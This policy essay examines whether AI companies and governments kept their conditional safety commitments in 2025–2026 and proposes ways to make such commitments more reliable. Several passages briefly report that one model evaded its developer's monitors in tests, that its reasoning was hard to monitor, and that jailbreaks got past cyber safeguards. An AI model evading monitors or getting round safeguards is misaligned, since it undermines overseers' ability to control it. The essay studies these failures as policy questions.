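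However, OpenAI wrote the safeguards for a Critical model only once it had a model to release, and then decided for itself whether they were good enough. Its published results leave room for doubt that they were. In tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, but some attempts still succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors in tests when told to. The model was on sale 27 days after the first announcement, which would have surprised readers of the 2025 framework who expected a halt.

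Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a September 28 Reuters report citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. No capability threshold required OpenAI to shelve the release. In August, the company had promised to demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, and it seems to have kept that promise at some commercial cost. But it had not published a pass mark, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the test results or checked it afterwards.

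Competition did not prevent either delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause in August because it believed its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Neither company stopped development altogether.

### Earlier voluntary pledges

Sixteen companies made an earlier and broader set of promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These voluntary commitments covered matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies' public conduct against them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

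These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promises without saying so. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, but without some disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether they kept their promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds by the next summit, in February 2025. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed the pledge, but METR counted 12 published frameworks, and publishing a framework is much easier than acting on it.

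In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI disbanded the team without ever giving it close to that share.

After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the American chemical industry set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so firms with poor records could join to improve their reputation. AI companies' frameworks are more specific, but they too depend mostly on embarrassment for enforcement.

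### Who predicted the companies' responses?

A commenter on Karnofsky's post reported telling Anthropic employees for years that nobody could secure a model against state-backed hackers on the company's timetable, and predicting that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. The commenter said that nearly all of them dismissed the prediction, and that employees stated more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, published after the prediction had come true. Still, it fits the record of American budget law, in which the most severe requirements rarely survived.

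In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow its development significantly because of a policy like these. Six months later, OpenAI interrupted some of its most important training. Whether that proves him wrong depends on whether a few weeks is significant and on what caused the interruption. The two-week pause apparently began before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra, which supports Karnofsky, but the restrictions announced on August 7 were a direct response to the threshold.

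## How have governments responded to AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the general public. US officials then had to decide how the government should respond to such models. Nobody had asked them beforehand what they would do, but they had spent more than a year saying how they would treat AI companies. Those statements amount to an implicit forecast that the government would leave decisions about releasing new models to the companies that built them.

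A policy position is only a rough forecast. An official who says AI shouldn't be regulated may be speaking to voters or investors, and may never have imagined a particular dangerous model. The record therefore shows how well officials' statements predicted the government's actions, but not whether any official was privately surprised.

### What officials said before Mythos

President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence",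 CIO Dive reported.

On March 20, 2026, less than three weeks before the Mythos announcement, the White House published its proposals for a national AI law. In them, it asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI (law firm Goodwin, *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

However, the government had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" weeks earlier, after a dispute over the company's contract for classified work, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). But the designation concerned the government's own use of Anthropic's models and did not suggest that officials would stop the public from using them.

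### An order dropped three hours before the signing

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could find and fix flaws before hackers found them. Scripps News reported that banks and other institutions grew worried and added to the pressure on the government to vet the most powerful models. The White House's cyber office met technology companies and trade groups, and officials discussed having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' sources said work on this plan began before Mythos. Many of the ideas under discussion had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked.

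By May the White House had drafted an order that would let developers voluntarily ask the government whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". They could also choose to share such a model with officials for up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that the draft explicitly did not authorise any licensing requirement.

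Trump called off the signing of his AI executive order on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI and crypto czar in late March, had phoned him that morning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump in the previous day or so, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that the arguments against the order appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office.

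Others wanted the order signed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risk seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). Days before the planned ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from the president's movement had asked him to go further and make testing mandatory.

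Trump's public reason was that he didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. None of the reported objections was that Mythos couldn't do what Anthropic had described. Officials had had the evidence for six weeks, and those against the order seem to have believed it but not wanted to act on it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day wait was a real drawback. But they warned that without an orderly process, a White House "under immense political pressure" would respond to a serious AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together quickly. They called this "a recipe for overreach". Such a response came 17 days after their article appeared on May 26.

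### From a voluntary order to a ban in ten days

On June 2 Trump signed a narrower version of the order. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks had gotten the period for government access cut from 90 days to 30 and kept the scheme voluntary, although some officials pushed to make it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had also pushed for the disclaimer about licensing.

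The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. They had to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were over the threshold. The 30-day period would come before a developer shared a model with "other trusted partners", not necessarily before its public release.

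The order called for a threshold, the "if" half of an if-then commitment, but a developer whose model crossed that threshold had no duty to do anything.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

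The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to an American company's warning to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails. The company said this would let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

The disclaimer in the June order did not prevent this, because it limited only what that section of the order authorised, and the Commerce Department relied on export-control law. A careful lawyer might have noticed this gap on June 2, but would still have had trouble predicting the letter. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and all three were still on its website. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests some legislators thought the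 department lacked that power. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued, but the Commerce Department ended the controls itself. On June 26 it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. The following week it withdrew the June 12 restrictions altogether, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that DW describes. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. So officials relaxed the measure, as well as imposing it, in response to new information, though they didn't publish the evaluation.

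### OpenAI is asked to wait

Later in June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, as a limited preview and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company began the general release on July 9, after what Quartz (2026) described as the administration's approval.

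Sol had not reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government may have been using a lower threshold, or it may not have set one yet, since its deadline for doing so was more than a month away.

The table compares officials' stated positions with what the government did.

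| Position | What the government did |
|---|---|
| AI needs no new federal rulemaking body (March 2026) | Gave the work to existing agencies |
| Nothing should get in the way of the lead over China (May 2026) | Caused Anthropic to withdraw two leading American models for about three weeks |
| The review order authorises no licensing (June 2) | Required a licence for two models ten days later, under another law |
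| Companies choose whether to take part (June 2) | Asked OpenAI to delay a general release, which it did for 13 days |

Someone could have correctly forecast from these positions that Congress would pass no licensing law. If they had also forecast that the government would not stop the public from using a new model, they would have been right for nearly 17 months and then badly wrong.

### A framework that few people could read

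In July the administration took further steps to decide which companies and agencies would get early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had made themselves. An official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the June order had called for, also opened that month.

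On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework would not restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, after their release.

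The framework's exception for open and foreign models is large. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that these models are four to seven months behind the leading American ones. If so, the capabilities that Anthropic announced in April would reach them between August and November.

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The large developers had seen it, but open-source developers had mostly been left out. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records and received 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still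 unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed which models it might cover.

Keeping the tests themselves secret is justifiable, because a detailed list of what the NSA looks for could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The government seems to have less reason to hide what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Without knowing that, outsiders can't predict what officials will do or check afterwards whether they followed their own rules. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be at the Critical level and released it in September with limits on who could use its cyber functions. The public couldn't tell whether the government had asked for any of those limits.

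On September 29 Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives, who signed a White House accord. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a non-binding agreement under which companies will set up internal controls, test their systems and use independent evaluators. Vance again said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), so at least the government's rhetoric had returned to its original position.

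### When a request works like a licence

Conner had already argued in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government now in effect licenses new models. The Center for American Progress, which published the piece, is a think tank that often opposes Trump. Conner grants that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic.

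When the limits on GPT-5.6 ended, one official disputed that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying no such permission is necessary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is legally correct. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the administration couldn't have used the June order to create mandatory licensing without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

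But a company can have good reason to treat a request as an order. Suppose a short delay would cost it $100 million, while a ban on a finished model would cost it $1 billion. It should accept the delay if it thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points:

0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million

After June 12, a company could easily have put the chance higher than that. The figures are invented. A company might also cooperate because it shares the government's concern or wants its business, and OpenAI had both reasons. The best test would be for a company to refuse a request, but no leading developer is known to have done so.

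Conner's phrase therefore seems fair for June and early July, when officials decided who could use three of the most capable models. Whether it fits the months since is less certain, because outsiders don't know what officials ask of companies under the framework or how often they have asked for a delay.

### What moved officials

The US government had shown little interest in reviewing AI models before release, but within weeks of the Mythos announcement it was drafting an order to do so. The most obvious explanation for the change is new evidence. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cybersecurity in the White House during Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that officials had been through "an education" since returning to office. Will Loucks of the White House's cyber office said in July that attackers were moving faster at every stage of an operation.

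Evidence explains the timing less well. Trump dropped a mild order six weeks after the Mythos announcement, and his government imposed a much harsher measure three weeks after that. The June warning about the guardrails was new, but CyberScoop reports that the capabilities it described were already available in older commercial, open-source and Chinese models. However, Anthropic had since put a stronger model on general sale, and officials may reasonably have cared more about that than about a capability restricted to a few partners.

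The evidence of danger then grew stronger while the government response grew weaker. After OpenAI's July hacking incident and its September finding about Astra, the main public response was a non-binding accord. Officials may have asked for more in private or trusted OpenAI's safeguards, but nobody could have predicted their public response from the models' danger alone.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible motive for the export controls. It was fighting the company in court when it imposed them, and Conner lists this history among his reasons for distrust. Anthropic received a legal order with no notice, while OpenAI received a request, but this could be because Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 wasn't. The government also restricted OpenAI just two weeks after the export controls, for a model whose cyber abilities fell below OpenAI's own top threshold,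 and it had been looking for ways to let agencies use Mythos despite its ban on Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The quarrel might explain why the controls were so abrupt, but it can't explain the whole change.

Officials used competition with China to justify opposing policies. Trump cited it when he dropped the May order. When the Commerce Department restricted the models in June, it cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use them. A forecaster who knew only that officials wanted to stay ahead of China could not have predicted which policy they would choose. Even a stable goal is useless for predicting a response if new evidence can change which policy the goal supports.

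Personnel changes explain less of the government's response than they seem to. Sacks continued to influence regulation after he left the White House, less than two weeks before the Mythos announcement. He stopped the order with a phone call in May and got most of what he wanted in the new one in June. Bessent gained influence after the announcement without changing jobs.

In May, Sacks and the heads of two companies privately persuaded Trump to drop the order, and in June a company's private warning to top officials prompted the controls. New evidence probably explains why the government became willing to act at all, but what it did on a given day seems to have depended heavily on who had contacted top officials most recently and which department had a legal power it could use. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had been on the losing side, so grievances may have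 influenced the details.

### The cost of predicting that one will do nothing

In this case officials did more than they had said they would, whereas most of the governments and companies in earlier cases did less. Projection bias or the tendency to discount imagined evidence could explain why they did more, but one case can't show that either was the cause.

When officials forecast that they won't act, nobody prepares. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, said the Trump administration had dismissed the risks, so there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". PYMNTS reported that he called the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan had served the other party, but the June letter supports his criticism. A department that had expected to restrict a model someday could have worked out how to do it without making the company switch it off for every American as well.

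The opponents of the May order may also have misjudged how their own side would behave. They feared that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing, but the government, which had no working review process, imposed a licence requirement within a month. An agreed process might not have prevented this, since the June order had already started to set one up, but a tested procedure would have given officials another option.

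### Governments that had promised something

All this evidence comes from one government, whose president changes course unusually often, and concerns one kind of danger. Governments that had committed to a response in advance might have been easier to predict.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were models that could help people get chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The declaration from the Paris summit contained no thresholds, and the United States and the UK declined to sign it for other reasons.

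Most of the companies that signed the parallel Seoul pledge published their own thresholds. The governments had promised only to work on thresholds, and they did not do even that together. The United States had joined the Seoul agreement under Biden. By the time of the Paris summit, Trump had been in office for three weeks, and his officials were responsible for keeping a promise that the previous administration had made.

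The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, but it does so by agreement with their developers and can't block a release. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The EU came closest to a conditional policy. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2025 lists offensive cyber capability among the risks to assess. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw a model.

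The EU's threshold is public, so developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross it. But it is based on how much computation was used to train the model rather than on what the model can do. The NSA's threshold in the American scheme should track danger more closely, but it isn't public.

The duties in the EU's law had applied since August 2025, but under a timetable legislators set in 2024, the Commission's power to enforce them was not due to begin until August 2, 2026. When the United States imposed its controls on June 12, the EU had a law that covered such models but could not use its penalties for another seven weeks.

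In June, the US Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 for people in London and Berlin, then restored it. Neither decision tested whether British or European officials would have restricted the model themselves.

American policy may also affect what officials in allied countries can learn about future models. In May, according to Axios, a technology industry source asked whether companies that gave the US government early access to a model could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. In October, Conner still counted this among the framework's open questions. If companies can't share models this way, officials in those countries might respond to a dangerous capability only after the developer and the US government had decided to release the model.

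## How can a conditional AI policy depend less on the forecast?

Officials who can't reliably predict what they will do can still write policies that rely less on the prediction. Seven remedies have some support in theory or experience. A few take a decision away from the official who made the forecast, while the rest help her forecast better or prepare her to act as she predicted.

### Let the safeguard start by itself

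The simplest remedy is to have the safeguard take effect by default when a model crosses the threshold, unless an official records a decision to stop it. Germany's emergency brake worked more uniformly once it no longer required each state to make a decision, and the Swiss carbon levy rose every time emissions exceeded their target by enough to trigger an increase. But the US Congress has cancelled its automatic pay-as-you-go cuts whenever they were due, so a default isn't enough if the people it constrains can easily switch it off.

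Much depends on how many people must agree to stop the safeguard. Suppose again that a restriction needs approval from a regulator, a security agency and a minister, who each have an 80 percent chance of wanting it and decide independently. All three approve about 51 percent of the time. If the restriction instead starts by itself and all three must agree to stop it, the chance that it stays in force is:

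1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

If three officials must all approve a planned response, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting it, the chance that it goes ahead is 51 percent. If the response instead takes effect by default unless all three agree to stop it, the chance is about 99 percent. If any one of them can stop it alone, the chance is 51 percent again, and the default adds only a record of who stopped it. If the three always think alike, the chance is 80 percent under every arrangement.

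### Who decides that a model has crossed the threshold

A second remedy is to have an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and let the rule determine the response. A company that would have to pay for a safeguard has a reason to conclude that its model doesn't need one, and a minister who would have to impose the safeguard may have a reason to conclude the same.

Experts broadly like this idea. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society how strongly they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

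| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| State actors should check | 0.89 |
| AI companies should check | 0.79 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
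| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants agreed less about what should follow. They rated a statement that crossing a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on releasing the system. The average score was exactly 0, mainly because participants thought estimates of risk were too unreliable. They were more willing (0.83) to have a company pause if its model crossed a capability threshold and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

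The survey took place in autumn 2024, before companies had much experience of crossing their own thresholds. Many participants came from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good tool. Private-sector participants were less keen than others on having companies tell an independent public body when they cross a threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

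An independent body also has weaknesses. It needs access to companies' models and internal data, and if companies can withdraw that access, its members may hesitate to upset them. It may also be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful product.

Appointing a panel with staggered terms might help. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, modelled a central bank run by two people with overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others are tempted to let inflation rise to create jobs. A newcomer who feels that temptation has a reason to vote strictly at first, because a tough reputation will be useful later. She gives up that reputation only when the economy suffers a large enough shock. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis, without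 anyone having to define a crisis in advance. This is only a model, and AI testers face different temptations, but it suggests that a panel whose members join at different times and publish their votes might judge more steadily than a single official.

### A price for setting the rule aside

Any rule will sometimes be wrong, so the people who write it usually want an escape clause. It is hard to write one that officials will use when the rule is wrong but not when it is only inconvenient.

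The political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a solution for central banks in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but keeps the power to override the banker, at some harm to itself. In normal times that harm outweighs the benefit of an override, so the banker can keep inflation low. In a severe slump the benefit would be greater, so the banker gives way just enough that the government has no reason to step in. According to Mihov and Sibert's summary, this arrangement works better than both an independent banker who shares the public's preferences and an independent one who is stricter.

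A simplified version for AI shows why the penalty for waiving a safeguard matters. Suppose models cross a regulator's threshold ten times. In nine cases, waiving the safeguard would harm the public by 2 units. In the tenth, the test was faulty, and a waiver would benefit the public by 10. The regulator cares about the public, but pressure from the company makes each waiver worth an extra 3 to her. The penalty for a waiver falls on her alone.

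| Arrangement | What she waives | Net effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | All ten | 10 − 18 = −8 |
| Rigid rule | Nothing | 0 |
| Override at a price of 5 | Only the faulty case | +10 |
| Override at a price of 15 | Nothing | 0 |

An ordinary waiver is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, and the justified one is worth 10 + 3 = 13, so at any price between 1 and 13 she will grant only the justified one. The people writing the rule therefore need only a rough forecast of the pressure she will face, but they do need one. If the pressure turns out to be worth 8 instead of 3, an ordinary waiver is worth 6 to her, and at a price of 5 she will waive everything. Projection bias makes such an underestimate likely, so they should probably set the price higher than seems necessary in calm times.

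It is harder to say what the penalty for breaking a commitment should be. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argued that it depends on who is watching. Voters can vote out a government, but few of them follow the details, so they may punish a justified exception as harshly as an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the two apart but have less power to punish. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to an expert audience, and its reputation did not suffer. Lohmann recommended having several audiences that watch different things.

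She also borrows an idea from German engineering, the *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break first and protect the rest of the machine. In an AI rule, the limit on sales could be such a part. An override would lift it but keep the company's duties to monitor the model and report incidents.

Escape clauses can also backfire. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied governments that promise to hold their currency's value fixed but can change it if they accept a political penalty. If workers expect the currency to lose value, they demand higher wages. Those wages raise unemployment unless the government lets the currency fall, so the government becomes more likely to use the clause. With the same penalty, a country may end up with the best possible outcome or with one far worse than it would get under a rate it could never change. Similarly, AI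 companies that expect a waiver may sign up customers before their safeguards are ready, which would make the waiver harder to refuse.

Mihov and Sibert add the practical objection that nobody can define an emergency precisely. The British Treasury may give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim such circumstances whenever it liked. The Treasury had not used the power by 2025. That is consistent with Lohmann's model, in which the threat alone is enough, but also with the power having no effect.

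### Build the response before the evidence comes

An official who correctly forecasts what she will want to do still can't act if she has no staff, legal power or working safeguard. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government write response plans with triggers, give each agency a clear role and place inspectors inside AI companies. The Commerce Department's 2026 controls on Anthropic's models showed what can happen without such a plan.

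*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, proposes a method for deciding what to prepare that doesn't require estimating how likely any scenario is. Planners collect varied scenarios in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to seize power. They then list things a government might need to do, such as containing a model that is already on sale. For each action in each scenario, they ask whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

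In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of their 65 government capabilities and judged that 12 generally needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with most of these capabilities might still fail. The numbers are only illustrative, because the research team did the ratings, with at most two raters for each.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries scored well under most of the priorities a government might have. This suggests that officials who disagree about the risks could still agree on some preparations. Two that need few resources are naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. But in the pilot, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model was decisive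 in 32 percent. The preparations officials can most easily agree on may therefore not be the ones that stop a crisis.

Money spent on preparation may be wasted, and the method doesn't include triggers, so officials still have to decide when to use what they have built. But preparation helps officials be able to act, which was the weakest step in the illustrative chain at the start.

### Alexander's question

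In a 1986 book on how officials use history, Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May urged officials to ask "Alexander's question" before any major decision. They named it after Russell Alexander's unanswered question at the 1976 swine flu meeting. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg give a short version: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?"

A good conditional policy states which facts would change the decision, by what date, and what the regulator would do instead. A regulator who plans to leave a model on sale might say that she will restrict it if, by June 1, either two independent teams get it to break into a defended network or investigators trace a serious attack to it. She should also say what would lead her to lift the restriction. In the experiment with coloured balls, thinking through both possible results sometimes helped.

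Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to publicly list the assumptions behind a decision, so that anyone could check them later. The vaccination plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough, that the programme would take three months and that Congress would not need to pass a law on liability. Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to work out which deadline applied to which decision.

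Experts may refuse to commit to odds. Neustadt and May suggest that the official tell them she is about to give the press a specific figure while they stand beside her, and ask whether it is right. If two experts give different odds, she can ask them why.

The case for asking Alexander's question rests mainly on hindsight about a few famous mistakes, and officials may answer it badly because people have trouble imagining evidence. But planners did adopt the point about swine flu. According to the History News Network, federal officials preparing for a later pandemic said they would not use the vaccine until there were signs that a pandemic had begun.

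### Crisis exercises

Exercises give officials something more vivid to react to than a line in a policy. RAND has built a large programme of them. Girven, who works on it, reports that his team ran nine AI crisis scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the two-hour sessions. The players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president, and a simulated national security adviser leads them through a crisis that is also a step towards much more powerful AI.

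*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, who faced a simulated pandemic after someone accidentally released a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks.

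These exercises can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, in which companies might sue and voters might lose their jobs. They are therefore better for finding missing powers and unclear responsibilities than for showing what officials will want to do.

Pandemic exercises before Covid-19 accurately identified such gaps. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic in Britain. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient. In 2019, the American exercise Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza virus that spread from China and killed 586,000 people in the United States. In the exercise, officials were confused about which agency was in charge and the country could not supply enough protective equipment, and much the same happened in 2020.

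Neither exercise led to enough change. When Covid-19 arrived, the British government had carried out fewer than half of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, partly because officials had moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Crimson Contagion ended only months before the pandemic, which left little time to fix anything. Cygnus did lead officials to draft emergency legislation that they later adapted for the coronavirus. An exercise is more likely to change something if each gap it finds has a named person responsible for fixing it, a budget and a date for a second test.

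### Why a public rule is not a personal plan

If-then plans, such as "if it is 7 a.m., I will go for a run", help individuals reach their goals. Psychologists call them implementation intentions. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's review *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means a typical person with such a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. A 2024 update covering 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and strongly wanted to reach the goal.

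We shouldn't expect the same from an if-then commitment on AI. The runner wrote her own plan, wants the result, and can see that it is 7 a.m. A public rule often binds people who never wanted it, and a company's lawyers can dispute whether a model has met the condition. Plans like hers help most when people forget or hesitate, but AI policies tend to fail because people disagree or have something to lose.

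Personal plans could still help with the small steps inside a policy. A duty officer might rehearse the rule "if the testing team reports a threshold crossing, I will call the panel's chair within an hour". She has no reason to resist making the call, and a lost hour or a missed email can matter.

### Keeping score

Officials could also record how they expect to respond and later compare that with what they did. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry for a similar purpose. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file dated plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Those with better plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Some would post a bond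 and lose it if they failed to act when their own conditions were met.

The bond also penalizes a company for breaking a promise, but it has to be large. A company that would lose $100 million by delaying a model has no financial reason to delay it just to keep a $20 million bond. Companies may also resist filing precise plans because, as Mengesha notes, vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors.

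Scoring officials' forecasts of their own actions requires many cases, and dangerous models may cross few thresholds. Suppose an official says she has an 80 percent chance of acting each time, but her true chance is 50 percent. In five independent cases, there is still a 6/32 chance, or about 19 percent, that she acts at least four times and looks as reliable as she claimed. Scorers could get more data from exercises and minor decisions, such as whether an agency ordered a second test by the date it had promised. Officials' forecasts may also work partly as commitments, as published interest-rate forecasts do, which makes them less useful as measurements.

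### Bad tests and outdated rules

The less an official can interfere with a rule, the more damage a bad test can do. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also raises a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models. On average it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones:

4.5 / (4.5 + 9.5) = 0.32

About two in three automatic bans would then fall on harmless models. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, so an unreliable test can also weaken the response to a later, correct alarm.

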